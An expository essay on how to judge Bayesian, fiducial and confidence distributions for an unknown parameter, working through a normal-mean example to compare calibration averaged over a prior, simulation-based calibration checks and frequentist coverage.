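# How to judge a probability distribution for an unknown parameter: calibration, coverage and similarity

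## Three kinds of probability distribution for an unknown parameter

Statistical inference is reasoning from data back to the process that produced them. It usually starts from a model, which is a family of probability distributions for the data. One or more unknown numbers, called parameters, pick out one member of the family. A parameter might be the average income in a city or the effect of a drug on mortality. From the data, a statistician can report a single best guess, an interval of plausible values, or a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values. This last report, a parameter distribution, is the most useful because anyone can use it to find the probability that the drug works at all, or works well enough to justify its price. Bayesian, fiducial and confidence methods all produce parameter distributions. Their results agree in some textbook problems but differ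 in many others, and statisticians have argued since at least 1930 about which to trust.

The argument has practical consequences. *Distributions for parameters* (Reid, 2022) discusses a clinical trial of two strategies for treating septic shock, in which 74 of 212 patients died under the new strategy and 92 of 212 under the old one. The investigators estimated a hazard ratio (roughly, the new death rate divided by the old) of 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.02. Because the interval included 1, they reported that the new strategy "did not reduce" mortality. A second team reanalysed the trial with a somewhat different model and starting assumptions that ranged from pessimistic to optimistic, and put the probability of a benefit between 0.94 and 0.99. If we treat the first team's interval as the central 95% of a distribution that is normal on the log scale, that probability is about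 0.97, so the two analyses barely differ numerically. We still need an account of what the 0.97 means and what would make one such number better than another.

We can test a forecaster's 70% chance of rain by collecting the days on which they gave that forecast and counting the wet ones. We can't test a probability for a parameter this way, because a parameter has a single fixed value. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, illustrated this with the thousandth decimal of π, which Neyman did not know but which does not depend on any random experiment. The average income of London's permanent residents in 1935 is also fixed. On Neyman's theory, the probability that it lay between £100 and £300 is either 0 or 1, and we can only learn which by learning the income. Neyman accepted that other theories of probability, such as that of Harold Jeffreys, allow values in between.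 But those values need a justification other than the frequency of the event, because the event has no frequency. For the Bayesian case, *Inferential Models* (2026) says that the scientific meaning of a posterior probability "must be earned", and that a formal prior alone does not earn it. The same holds for fiducial and confidence distributions.

### Bayesian answers from one observation

The simplest problem that raises the issues has a single measurement x from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, written N(θ,1). For example, θ could be a voltage, positive or negative, and x a single reading from a meter whose errors have a standard deviation of one unit. Numerical examples use x = 2.

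The density of x is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2). This expression is the model when θ is fixed and x varies, and the likelihood when x is fixed at the observed reading and θ varies. The likelihood ranks values of θ by how well each would have predicted the data. It is not a probability distribution, and one cannot add the likelihoods of separate values. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, compared the likelihood of "A or B" to the height of "Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant.

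Bayes' theorem turns the likelihood into a probability distribution at the price of one more ingredient, a prior distribution π(θ), which describes knowledge or belief about θ before the measurement. The result, the posterior distribution, has a density proportional to likelihood times prior:

π(θ | x) ∝ exp(−(x − θ)²/2) · π(θ)

If the prior is N(0,1), the exponent becomes −(x − θ)²/2 − θ²/2. Completing the square gives −(θ − x/2)² plus a term without θ, which is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. So the posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). For a reading of 2, it is N(1, 1/2), and its central 95% runs from −0.39 to 2.39. An interval that contains a stated share of the posterior probability is called a credible interval.

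Someone with no idea where θ lies may object to the prior N(0,1). The traditional alternative, which goes back to Laplace, is to treat all values alike by making π(θ) constant. A constant prior has an infinite integral over the real line, so it is improper and does not describe any possible way of drawing θ at random. The formula still gives a posterior, N(x,1), because the likelihood is already a normal curve in θ.

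As Martin (2023) notes in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens*, the posterior exists only if the likelihood times the prior has a finite integral. For example, if we toss a coin once, see heads, and put a constant prior on the log-odds of heads, the likelihood rises towards one as the log-odds grow, so the integral diverges and there is no posterior.

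A worse problem, which Fisher pressed, is that whether a prior is constant depends on how one writes the parameter. For example, φ = e^θ carries the same information as θ, so ignorance about one should be the same as ignorance about the other. But a constant prior on φ is a prior proportional to e^θ on θ, which gives the posterior N(x + 1, 1) for θ. The mean of this posterior is one standard deviation higher than the mean under a constant prior on θ.

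None of this is an objection to Bayes' theorem where a real prior exists. Fisher thought the calculation was "a perfectly direct argument" when θ is drawn from a "super-population" with a known distribution. Neyman called it theoretically perfect but of little use, because parameters are rarely random variables, and when they are, the statistician seldom knows their distribution.

### Fisher's fiducial argument

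Fisher wanted probability statements about a parameter without a prior. For the meter reading the argument goes like this.

1. Write the reading as x = θ + e, where the error e has the distribution N(0,1). Then e = x − θ is a pivot: a function of data and parameter whose sampling distribution does not depend on the parameter.
2. Before the measurement, therefore, any probability statement about e holds whatever θ may be. For instance, e exceeds −1.645 with probability 0.95.
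3. The reading arrives, x = 2. Go on using N(0,1) for e.
4. Solve for the parameter: θ = 2 − e. Since e is N(0,1), θ is N(2,1), and in general N(x,1).

This is the fiducial distribution. Fisher also gave a more general method. Let F(T, θ) be the probability that a statistic T, some summary of the data, falls below a given value when the parameter is θ. The fiducial density of θ is then −∂F/∂θ. Here F is Φ(x − θ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1), so the fiducial density is again that of N(x,1). Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, explains that the method works for one parameter if F is continuous, rises from 0 to 1 as T increases and falls from 1 to 0 as θ increases. F(T, θ) is then a pivot, uniform on (0,1) at every θ.

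Almost everything here is ordinary sampling theory. The disputed move is to keep the pivot's distribution after the data are in. Dawid describes it as exchanging one independence for another: sampling theory guarantees that the pivot is independent of the parameter, and the fiducial argument needs it to be independent of the data. These are different assumptions, and the running example shows how they come apart. If θ really does come from N(0,1), then after a reading of 2 the error e = 2 − θ has the distribution N(1, 1/2). Values of θ near 0 are common and values near 2 are not, so a reading of 2 is itself evidence that the meter erred upwards. Anyone who knows the prior cannot go on using N(0,1) for the error. This is presumably why Fisher required, as Dawid reports, that no prior information about the parameter be available and that the data be uninformative about the pivot. Dawid calls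 both conditions vague. (Lindley proved in 1958 that a one-parameter fiducial distribution matches a Bayesian posterior only in location problems like this one, possibly after a change of variables.)

The result also depends on the choice of pivot. With two readings, x₁ and x₂, instead of one, the pivot x₁ − θ leads to N(x₁, 1), while the error of the average, also a pivot, leads to a normal distribution around the average with variance 1/2. The four steps allow the first choice even though it ignores x₂. In his early writings Fisher ruled it out by stipulating that the argument start from a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that loses no information about the parameter.

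### From confidence intervals to a confidence distribution

Neyman reached the same numbers without treating θ as random. A confidence interval is a pair of limits, computed from the data, that enclose the parameter with a stated probability whatever the parameter's value. The interval from x − 1.96 to x + 1.96 encloses θ exactly when x is within 1.96 of θ, which happens with probability 0.95 whatever θ is. Coverage is how often a procedure captures the true value over repeated samples with the parameter held fixed.

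The 0.95 is the probability that the procedure produces an interval containing θ. When the reading is 2, the interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96. Neyman denied that θ lies in this interval with probability 0.95, because θ is either in it or outside it. He compared this to the position of a gambling bank's owner, who knows how often the bank will win in the long run, whatever the gamblers bet on. Learning that the ball has stopped at sector 1 does not help the owner guess where they placed their money.

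A single 95% interval leaves out a good deal. It does not express the sense in which θ is more likely to be near the middle than near the ends, or, if it is outside, probably not far outside. Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, saw no reason in simple problems not to keep the intervals at all levels at once and call the result a confidence distribution. The construction takes three lines. For any level α, the one-sided interval from −∞ up to x + z has coverage α if z is the point that N(0,1) exceeds with probability 1 − α. With x = 2 the upper limits are 0.36 at the 5% level, 2 at the 50% level and 3.64 at the 95% level. Now turn the question round and ask, for each θ, at which level it is the upper limit. The answer is

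C(θ, x) = Φ(θ − x)

and as a function of θ this is the distribution function of N(x,1).

In the modern definition, given by Hjort and Schweder (2017) in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, a data-dependent distribution function is a confidence distribution if its value at the true parameter is uniform on (0,1) over repeated samples. The example meets this definition because the function equals Φ(θ₀ − x) at the true value θ₀, θ₀ − x is N(0,1) over repeated readings, and Φ of an N(0,1) variable is uniform. The definition doesn't mention intervals, but the quantiles of C provide them: its 5% and 95% points bound a 90% confidence interval. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) calls the sampling distribution of an estimator *ex ante*, since it describes what the data might be, and calls the confidence distribution, which comes from inverting the sampling distribution,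 *ex post*.

Neither the fiducial nor the confidence construction requires a known variance. When the standard deviation is unknown, the pivot is the difference between the sample mean and the true mean, divided by the estimated standard error. This pivot follows Student's t distribution, and both constructions turn it into a t distribution for the true mean, centred on the sample mean. Counts are harder to handle. Fisher restricted the fiducial argument to continuous statistics, and the standard Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals for binomial data contain the true value more often than their stated level because counts are discrete.

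### One formula, three interpretations

Four routes have now led to two answers.

| Route | What it adds to the model | Parameter distribution | Probability that θ > 0 when x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, N(0,1) prior | a proper prior | N(x/2, 1/2) | 0.921 |
| Bayes, flat prior | an improper prior | N(x, 1) | 0.977 |
| Fiducial | the pivot keeps its distribution after the data | N(x, 1) | 0.977 |
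| Confidence | nothing | N(x, 1) | 0.977 |

The gap can be much wider than in the last column. For example, the probability that θ exceeds 2 is 0.5 under N(2, 1) but only 0.079 under N(1, 1/2).

The results in the last three rows agree, but they are interpreted differently. For a Bayesian, the statement that θ is below 3.64 with probability 0.95 expresses a degree of belief, to be acted on like any other 95% chance. *Distributions for Parameters*, Reid's handbook chapter with the same title as the earlier talk, separates Jeffreys's rational, impersonal degree of belief from Leonard Savage's personal one. With an improper prior, the belief is odd in either case, since no proper prior belief led to it.

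As a confidence statement, the 0.95 means that the rule that produced 3.64 gives a number above the true value in 95% of samples. This coverage guarantee applies to intervals whose endpoints are quantiles of the distribution, but not necessarily to other sets of values or to quantities computed from θ. Bradley Efron, whom Reid quotes, admitted that spreading probability over the parameter in this way is "logically incorrect", but found it intuitively powerful.

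Fiducial probability falls between the other two kinds and is the hardest to define. Fisher called it a definite probability statement about the parameter but explained it by a frequency. In his example, a sample of four pairs has a correlation of 0.99, and the fiducial probability that the population correlation is below about 0.765 is 5%. With some prior, the posterior probability would be 10% instead. Fisher saw no contradiction, because the two percentages are different frequencies. If we draw populations at random from that prior and sample four pairs from each, then among the populations whose sample correlation is exactly 0.99, one in ten has a true correlation below 0.765. The 5% applies to samples of four pairs from any populations, with the fiducial limit recalculated for each sample. The true correlation is below that limit in one sample out of twenty.

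That second count is a coverage statement, as Neyman would have given it, which leaves open what the word "probability" adds. Martin argues that Fisher wanted something more ambitious, a prior-free distribution that could be used as freely as a Bayesian's, and that later debate lost sight of this by asking only about confidence limits. Cox was willing to accept a measure of uncertainty with no direct frequency interpretation, but insisted on "some pretty clear-cut practical meaning", which fiducial probability had never been shown to have except where it coincides with confidence. Cox's demand seems fair, and it is hard for the kind of distribution Fisher wanted to meet.

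### What "represents what is known" could mean

Statisticians of all schools want a parameter's distribution to represent what is known about the parameter. That can mean at least three things, and a distribution can do well by one meaning and badly by another.

Judging a probability distribution for an unknown parameter θ can mean checking its agreement with frequencies: statements given probability 0.95 should be true 95% of the time. This requires a set of repetitions, and Fisher's correlation example shows that more than one set is possible. If each repetition draws a new θ from a specified prior and then new data from the model, the criterion is prior-averaged calibration. If θ stays fixed and only the data vary, the criterion is coverage, which must hold at every θ. A stricter version also applies to statements about quantities computed from θ, where the danger is false confidence,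 a high chance over repeated samples of giving high probability to a particular false statement.

It can also mean correct use of all the information in this sample. The two meter readings show that correct coverage does not guarantee this. The distribution N(x₁, 1) has perfect coverage at every θ, but it does not represent what is known, because it ignores the second reading. Cox pointed out that good accounts of confidence theory also require intervals to be as narrow as possible, which rules out ignoring a reading in this way. But average width over all samples can still mislead about the observed sample. Use of the information in this sample is therefore judged by conditional coverage, which counts only samples that share a stated feature with the observed one, and by a search for relevant subsets. These are sets of samples within which coverage stays above, or stays below, the stated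 level by a fixed margin for every value of the parameter.

Finally, a probability can mean closeness to a chance that everyone understands. Calling a proposition 95% probable then means that one's uncertainty about it resembles one's uncertainty about drawing a white ball from an urn in which 95 of the 100 balls are white. *Physical, subjective and analogical probability* (Bowater, 2022) builds a theory on this comparison that includes the criteria of similarity and external strength. The definition does not use long-run frequencies or Bayes' theorem.

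Scoring rules, which penalise a stated distribution once the true value is known, and distances between distributions are not tied to any one interpretation of a distribution. Anyone using a distance has to justify the choice of target distribution. Scores have to be averaged, which again raises the choice between averaging over a prior and averaging at fixed θ.

The meaning of "calibration" varies across this literature. When Reid asks that Bayesian statements be calibrated, this means that posterior limits should have the stated frequency with the parameter held fixed, which is coverage. In writing on forecasts and much Bayesian work, calibrated probabilities match frequencies on average over cases with different true values, which is closer to prior-averaged calibration. The word also has uses unrelated to either of these. Metrologists calibrate an instrument by comparing it with known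 standards, survey statisticians calibrate weights so that a sample reproduces known population totals, and modellers calibrate a simulation by tuning its inputs until the output fits observations.

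## Calibration averaged over a prior

Calibration is simplest for forecasts of events whose outcomes become known. A rain forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability they use, it rains on that proportion of the days they give it. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, notes that experienced weather forecasters do fairly well by this standard. But someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every day also does fairly well.

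*Calibeating* (2022) gives an extreme case in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the constant 50% doesn't help someone decide whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule distinguishes them. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, is zero for the alternating forecasts and 1/4 for the constant ones. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it shows that a forecaster is doing something wrong, but a forecaster who passes may still know very little.

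### What a coherent forecaster expects

A forecaster is coherent if all their probabilities come from one joint distribution over future events, which they update by conditioning on whatever happens. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Suppose that each day the forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far. A critic picks a set of test days by any rule that decides on each day before its weather is known, since otherwise the critic could pick only dry days. Under the forecaster's own distribution, it has probability one that, if the test set is infinite, the difference between the proportion of wet test days and the average forecast for them tends to zero as the test days accumulate. For example, if the critic picks days with forecasts near 30%, the forecaster should expect about 30% of them to be wet in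 the long run, which is ordinary calibration.

The proof starts from the fact that each error (outcome minus forecast) has mean zero given what the forecaster knew the day before. Dividing the error on the n-th test day by n and adding up the results gives a running total that is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its present value. A yes-or-no outcome has variance at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a limit, and Kronecker's lemma, a standard result on series, then implies that the plain average of the errors converges to zero.

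Dawid found the theorem awkward for the theory of coherence. Suppose 80% of the daily maximum temperatures in Denver exceed the forecaster's stated medians. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each temperature has an independent 50% chance of exceeding its median, so a coherent forecaster has to attribute the record to bad luck. Using this record to correct future forecasts would be incoherent. Only a distribution that could not be miscalibrated, whatever the weather, would avoid the conflict, and Dawid thought the existence of one "doubtful, although not impossible".

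*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no coherent forecaster can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. In its counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. After a forecast a of at most ½, it rains with probability a + ½; after a higher forecast, it rains with probability 1 − a. So it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast, and no forecast matches its frequency. Such weather is contrived, but *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) proves that the sequences on which a given forecaster fails are typical in a topological sense, even though the forecaster gives them probability zero. Forecasters can escape Oakes's construction by randomising. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) reports Foster and Vohra's result that a suitable randomised rule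 is almost surely calibrated. That rule uses no meteorology, which is further evidence that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem and saw no paradox in it, because coherence requires only that beliefs fit together. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd day and stay dry on every even day is coherent, but will soon have a poor record. I think this is right, but it means that a forecaster's confidence in their own calibration is no evidence that they are calibrated.

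A further difficulty with parameters is that the statistician seldom learns the true value. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that coherent assessors always expect to be calibrated if they know the earlier outcomes, but only under extra conditions if they do not. For a parameter, therefore, the repetitions are usually imaginary. The statistician specifies how true values arise, then calculates or simulates what would happen.

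### Strong and weak calibration

Suppose a method reports a parameter distribution with distribution function F_x after the reading x. Evaluate this function at the true value:

u = F_x(θ)

This number, the probability integral transform, is the probability that the reported distribution assigns to values at or below the true θ. If the method reports N(1, 1/2) and the true θ is 1.5, then u is about 0.76. If a method's 10% points exceed the true θ 10% of the time, its 20% points 20% of the time, and so on, then its values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

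Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, base their definition of strong calibration on this. They draw θ from a prior, then draw x from the model with that θ. A method is strongly calibrated to that prior and model if u is uniform on (0,1) and stays uniform when any reasonably well-behaved function of θ, such as θ³ or e^θ, replaces θ. The function cannot be constant over a range of values, because that would create ties. A confidence distribution also has a uniform u, but with θ fixed and only x varying, whereas here both vary.

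The posterior is strongly calibrated to its own prior. Drawing θ from the prior and then x from the model produces pairs (θ, x) with a certain joint distribution. One can produce the same pairs in the opposite order, by drawing x from its overall distribution and then θ from the posterior given x. So among the pairs with a particular x, the distribution function of θ is exactly F_x, and for any number t between 0 and 1

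P(F_x(θ) ≤ t | x) = P(θ ≤ F_x⁻¹(t) | x) = F_x(F_x⁻¹(t)) = t

Since u is uniform at each x, it is also uniform over all values of x together. The same argument applies to a function of θ. This calibration holds only on average over the prior. For example, the central 95% interval of N(x/2, 1/2) contains θ more than 95% of the time when θ is near 0 and less often when θ is far from 0.

A method that ignores the reading and always reports the prior, N(0,1), also passes, because u = Φ(θ) is uniform when θ is drawn from N(0,1). This is the base-rate forecaster again. Many methods between the prior and the full posterior pass too. With two readings x₁ and x₂, the correct posterior under an N(0,1) prior is N((x₁ + x₂)/3, 1/3), but the posterior from x₁ alone, N(x₁/2, 1/2), is also strongly calibrated. Cockayne and colleagues conclude that one needs other criteria besides calibration, such as statistical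 efficiency.

Strong calibration does rule out distributions of the wrong width. If the posterior mean stays at x/2 but the variance is halved to 1/4, the central 95% intervals contain θ only 83% of the time. If the variance is instead doubled to 1, they contain it 99.4% of the time.

Weak calibration requires only that the reported distributions, averaged over all the readings that the prior and model generate, equal the prior. The posterior meets this condition because x/2 has variance 1/2 over repeated draws and the posterior adds another 1/2, for a total of 1, the prior's variance. Cockayne and colleagues prove that strong calibration implies weak calibration, and they use a method they call "mirror Bayes" to show that the converse is false. Mirror Bayes flips the sign of the reading before applying Bayes' theorem, so it reports N(−x/2, 1/2). Since x is as likely to be positive as negative,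 the average is still N(0,1), and the method is weakly calibrated. But for a reading of 2 it reports a distribution centred on −1, and its 95% intervals contain θ only 62% of the time.

### Simulation-based calibration checking

Few posteriors outside textbooks have a formula, so statisticians compute them with software that produces random draws. Mistakes in the model code or the algorithm are common enough that the output needs testing. Simulation-based calibration checking turns the calibration proof into a test. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as follows.

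1. Draw a true value of θ from the prior.
2. Draw data from the model with that θ.
3. Give the data, but not θ, to the software, and obtain a number of draws from its posterior, say 1,000.
4. Count how many of these draws lie below the true θ. This count is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat the first four steps a few hundred times and compare the ranks with a uniform distribution.

If the software is correct, the true value and the 1,000 draws are all independent draws from the same posterior, given the data, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks. The distributions are too narrow if the ranks pile up at both ends, and too wide if they pile up in the middle.

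Cai and colleagues ran this check on the normal model of the running example with 200 repetitions. The exact posterior gave uniform ranks, up to simulation noise. When they shrank its standard deviation by a factor of 3, the ranks were no longer uniform, and widening the shrunken posterior by a factor of 3.08 best restored calibration.

However, software that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior also produces uniform ranks. Many statisticians, including Cockayne and colleagues, considered this a limitation of the whole approach.

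### Ranking quantities that depend on the data

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that the limit comes from ranking only functions of θ. Nothing in the argument for uniform ranks requires this. In step 4 one can choose any quantity f(θ, x) that depends on both parameter and data, and count how many draws give a smaller value of f than the true θ does, with x fixed at the simulated reading. Given x, the truth and the draws are still interchangeable if the software is correct, so the ranks are still uniform. (If there are ties, one places the true value at random among them.)

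The data help expose software that returns the prior N(0,1). The true θ is positive in 75% of simulated cases with a positive reading and 25% of those with a negative reading, but half of the software's draws are positive in both groups. The ranks are therefore too high in the first group and too low in the second, and pooling the groups cancels these errors. Modrák and colleagues proved that if the reported distribution of a quantity is wrong but its ranks are uniform overall, the ranks are not uniform within some subset of the data. One could check subsets separately, but each would contain fewer simulations. It is better to rank a quantity that makes the errors add up, such as θ when x is positive and −θ when x is negative. The true value of this quantity is positive in 75% of all cases, but only half of the draws are.

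By default, they recommend ranking the likelihood as well as the individual parameters. In the running example, the true θ has a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for correct software. Their own test used pairs of correlated measurements. When the software ignored the data entirely, quantities based on the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a few simulations, but the ranks of the parameters and of their sum, difference and product stayed uniform. When it ignored one of three observations, the error took about 20 simulations to detect. When it ignored one of twenty, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations, although the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the error fairly quickly.

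They also proved that, in principle, nothing can escape. Let π(θ | x) be the correct posterior density and φ(θ | x) the density that the software actually uses. Rank their ratio:

g(θ, x) = π(θ | x) / φ(θ | x)

The ranks of g are uniform if and only if the two densities agree, apart from a set of cases with probability zero. Since π = g · φ, the correct posterior gives more weight than φ to values of θ with a large g and less to values with a small g. True values follow π and the software's draws follow φ, so the true values tend to have the larger g. This difference is in the same direction for every reading, so it cannot cancel across readings.

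Computing g requires the correct posterior, and if we already have that, it would make more sense to compare the two densities directly, as Modrák and colleagues say. This makes g impractical for testing software. The theorem also defines the correct posterior as the one that follows from the prior used in step 1, which matters a great deal for comparing Bayesian and fiducial distributions. That posterior is a sensible target for a programmer who has chosen a prior and wants to know whether the code implements it, but the theorem gives no reason to choose that prior.

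### The meter reading under an N(0,1) prior

We can now put the fiducial distribution through the same checks. Since it is N(x,1), and x = θ + e,

u = Φ(θ − x) = Φ(−e)

which is uniform. On θ itself, the fiducial distribution passes exactly, just as the posterior N(x/2, 1/2) does.

At x = 2, however, the fiducial probability that θ is below 2 is 0.50, and the posterior probability is 0.92. The posterior is right in this simulation, because θ is below 2 in 92% of the cases with a reading very close to 2. The fiducial distribution still passes because it has the opposite error for readings near −2, where θ is below the reading in only 8% of cases. Overall, θ is below the reading in 75% of cases with positive readings and 25% of cases with negative readings, which average to the 50% that the fiducial distribution gives every time. If we flip the sign of θ for negative readings before ranking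 it, the difference shows up, as it did for the prior.

θ² reveals it too, without any reference to the data. The fiducial distribution always gives a probability below one half to the event that θ² is smaller than x². For x = 2 this event means that θ lies between −2 and 2, and N(2,1) puts just under half its probability there. But in the simulation the event occurs in about 65% of cases. A reading is the true value plus an error, and adding an error tends to move it away from zero. The average value of θ² is 1, and the average value that the fiducial distributions give it is 3.

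It is no accident that θ² works. Dividing the posterior density by the fiducial density gives

g(θ, x) = √2 · exp(x²/4 − θ²/2)

For any given reading, g strictly decreases as θ² increases. Modrák and colleagues proved that strictly increasing and strictly decreasing transformations leave the outcome of the check unchanged, so ranking θ² is equivalent to ranking g, the quantity in their theorem. The part of g that involves θ is the N(0,1) prior density, which is the only ingredient of the posterior missing from the fiducial distribution.

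Checking the likelihood, the recommended default, does not reveal the difference, because the likelihood depends only on the size of the error x − θ, and the fiducial distribution describes the error as N(0,1), which is correct on average over the simulation. Modrák and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a practical example, where the exponent in a change-of-variables formula was off by one. The mistake showed up slowly in the likelihood but quickly in the prior density, and they warn that the likelihood is "not a panacea", particularly when the problem lies with the prior.

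The table compares four possible reports for the running example. The results depend heavily on which quantity is ranked. The last column is the test for weak calibration.

| Reported distribution | θ | θ² | Likelihood | θ, sign flipped when x < 0 | Average over readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, N(x/2, 1/2) | passes | passes | passes | passes | N(0,1), passes |
| Prior, N(0,1) | passes | passes | fails | fails | N(0,1), passes |
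| Fiducial, N(x, 1) | passes | fails | passes | fails | N(0,3), fails |
| Mirror Bayes, N(−x/2, 1/2) | fails | passes | fails | fails | N(0,1), passes |

Reports that pass on θ can also be compared by how narrow they are. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, recommend choosing the sharpest of the calibrated methods, meaning the one with the smallest uncertainty regions. The central 95% interval is 2.77 units wide under the posterior and 3.92 under both the fiducial distribution and the prior. The posterior is therefore the sharpest, but the fiducial distribution ties with the prior, which doesn't use the meter reading at all. That seems too harsh on the fiducial distribution, because it shifts with the reading and ties with the prior only because the prior has the same standard deviation as the meter's error.

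### The prior that generates the parameters

All these results came from a simulation in which θ has the distribution N(0,1). If the true voltages instead come from N(0,100), with a standard deviation of 10, someone who still reports N(x/2, 1/2) will have 95% intervals that contain θ only 22% of the time. The fiducial intervals still contain it 95% of the time. The sign-flipped quantity now gives only weak evidence against the fiducial distribution, because θ is below a positive reading in 53% of cases instead of 75%. When x = 2, the correct posterior for this simulation gives probability 0.51 to θ being below 2, close to the fiducial 0.50.

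| True values drawn from | 95% intervals from N(x/2, 1/2) that contain θ | 95% intervals from N(x, 1) that contain θ |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 95% | 95% |
| N(0, 100) | 22% | 95% |

Cai and colleagues show that changing step 1 can make an exact posterior for the observed data look miscalibrated. Some statisticians prefer to draw the true values from the posterior given the observed data, so that the simulations concentrate on plausible values. With this change, the exact posterior for the normal model with an N(0,1) prior no longer looks calibrated. Adjusting it until it does would move its mean from x/2 to 3x/4 and cut its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. For a reading of 2, the mean would go from 1 to 1.5. The original posterior was already correct, and Cai and colleagues call the adjustment "the wrong thing to do" from a Bayesian standpoint.

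Prior-averaged calibration therefore cannot settle a dispute between a Bayesian and a fiducialist about an unknown θ. If we allow every data-dependent quantity, then by the theorem of Modrák and colleagues only the posterior for the prior in step 1 passes, so the choice of prior determines the result. A Bayesian who believes in N(0,1) will simulate from it and find that N(x/2, 1/2) is perfectly calibrated. A colleague with a different proper prior will find the same of a different posterior. *The calibration question* (1984) reaches a similar conclusion about opinions in general. It rejects long-run frequency as a test of the probability of any event, and under the definition it proposes instead, every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated.

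The fiducial distribution N(x,1) fails the full set of checks under every proper prior. It is the posterior only for the improper constant prior, and nobody can carry out step 1 with that prior. The failure shrinks as the generating prior spreads out, and is already slight at a standard deviation of 10. A Bayesian might still call this a special weakness of the fiducial distribution, but any particular posterior also fails under every proper prior except its own, sometimes by much more (the 22% is an example).

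The fiducialist can reject the simulation from N(0,1). If the voltages are known to come from N(0,1), perhaps because the meter is measuring components from a well-documented production line, Fisher too would have used Bayes' theorem, so there is no dispute to settle. If nobody knows where the voltages come from, simulating from N(0,1) assumes what is in dispute. The simulation can still be useful as a warning. It shows someone who reports N(x,1) how far off they would be at x = 2 if the true values clustered around zero, and someone who reports N(x/2, 1/2) what they risk if the values are widely spread.

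One of the fiducial results holds for every prior. N(x,1) passes the check on θ even when the prior produces the same θ every time, because u = Φ(−e) depends only on the error.

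## Coverage at every value of the parameter

Someone who doesn't know where the voltages come from may want a guarantee that holds wherever they come from. Neyman's requirement provides one. A procedure with limits L(x) and U(x) has 95% coverage if

P_θ(L(x) ≤ θ ≤ U(x)) = 0.95 for every θ

where P_θ is the probability over repeated readings x with θ held fixed. If the model has other unknown parameters, the equation must hold whatever their values. Many textbooks ask only for at least 0.95.

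*Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* explains that Neyman's earlier papers treated the parameter as random. They required an interval to be right, say, 95% of the time on average under any distribution for the parameter, including one that puts all its probability on a single value. Such an interval must therefore be right 95% of the time at each value. Conversely, an interval that is right 95% of the time at every value is also right 95% of the time on average, whatever the distribution. The 1937 version therefore sets the same requirement but drops the distribution, which Neyman had come to see as artificial.

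The repetitions can involve different problems. If a statistician estimates a thousand different parameters under a thousand different models, all of them correct, and each procedure has 95% coverage, about 950 of the intervals will contain the true value.

### The posterior interval at fixed voltages

The central 95% interval of the posterior N(x/2, 1/2) is x/2 ± 1.386. Writing x = θ + e, the interval contains θ when e is within 2.772 of θ, so its coverage is

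Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772)

| True θ | Coverage of x/2 ± 1.386 | Coverage of x ± 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 95% |
| Average over N(0,1) | 95% | 95% |

Coverage falls because the prior pulls the interval towards zero. At θ = 3 the interval is centred on 1.5 on average, and its upper end averages 2.89, which is below the true value. Under the N(0,1) prior, only 0.3% of true values lie more than 3 from zero, and about 74% lie within 1.13 of zero, where coverage is above 95%.

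A Bayesian who believes the prior can therefore accept the 41% in exchange for shorter intervals at more likely voltages. Someone who wants a guarantee at each voltage can't accept it, but in this example they could use the flat prior, whose posterior is N(x,1). Statisticians call a prior chosen for its coverage a matching prior.

### Measuring coverage by simulation

Most procedures have no coverage formula, so statisticians estimate coverage by simulation. They fix a true value of θ, generate many data sets from the model, compute an interval from each and count how many intervals contain θ. They then repeat this at other values of θ. According to Bürkner and colleagues, this differs from the Bayesian check mainly in that the true value is fixed rather than drawn from a prior, and the intervals come from the sampling distribution of an estimate rather than from a posterior. But the same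 method can estimate the coverage of posterior intervals at a fixed θ.

The result depends on which values of θ the study includes. If a study of x/2 ± 1.386 used only θ = 0 and θ = 1, the interval would appear slightly cautious. A study with several unknown parameters needs many combinations of values, and even a fine grid leaves gaps.

The number of runs limits what the study can detect. If the true coverage is c, the proportion observed in R runs has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/R). With 1,000 runs and 95% coverage, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so any result between about 93.6% and 96.4% is consistent with correct coverage. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes 47,500 runs. In a study with dozens of settings, a few results will fall outside the expected range by chance.

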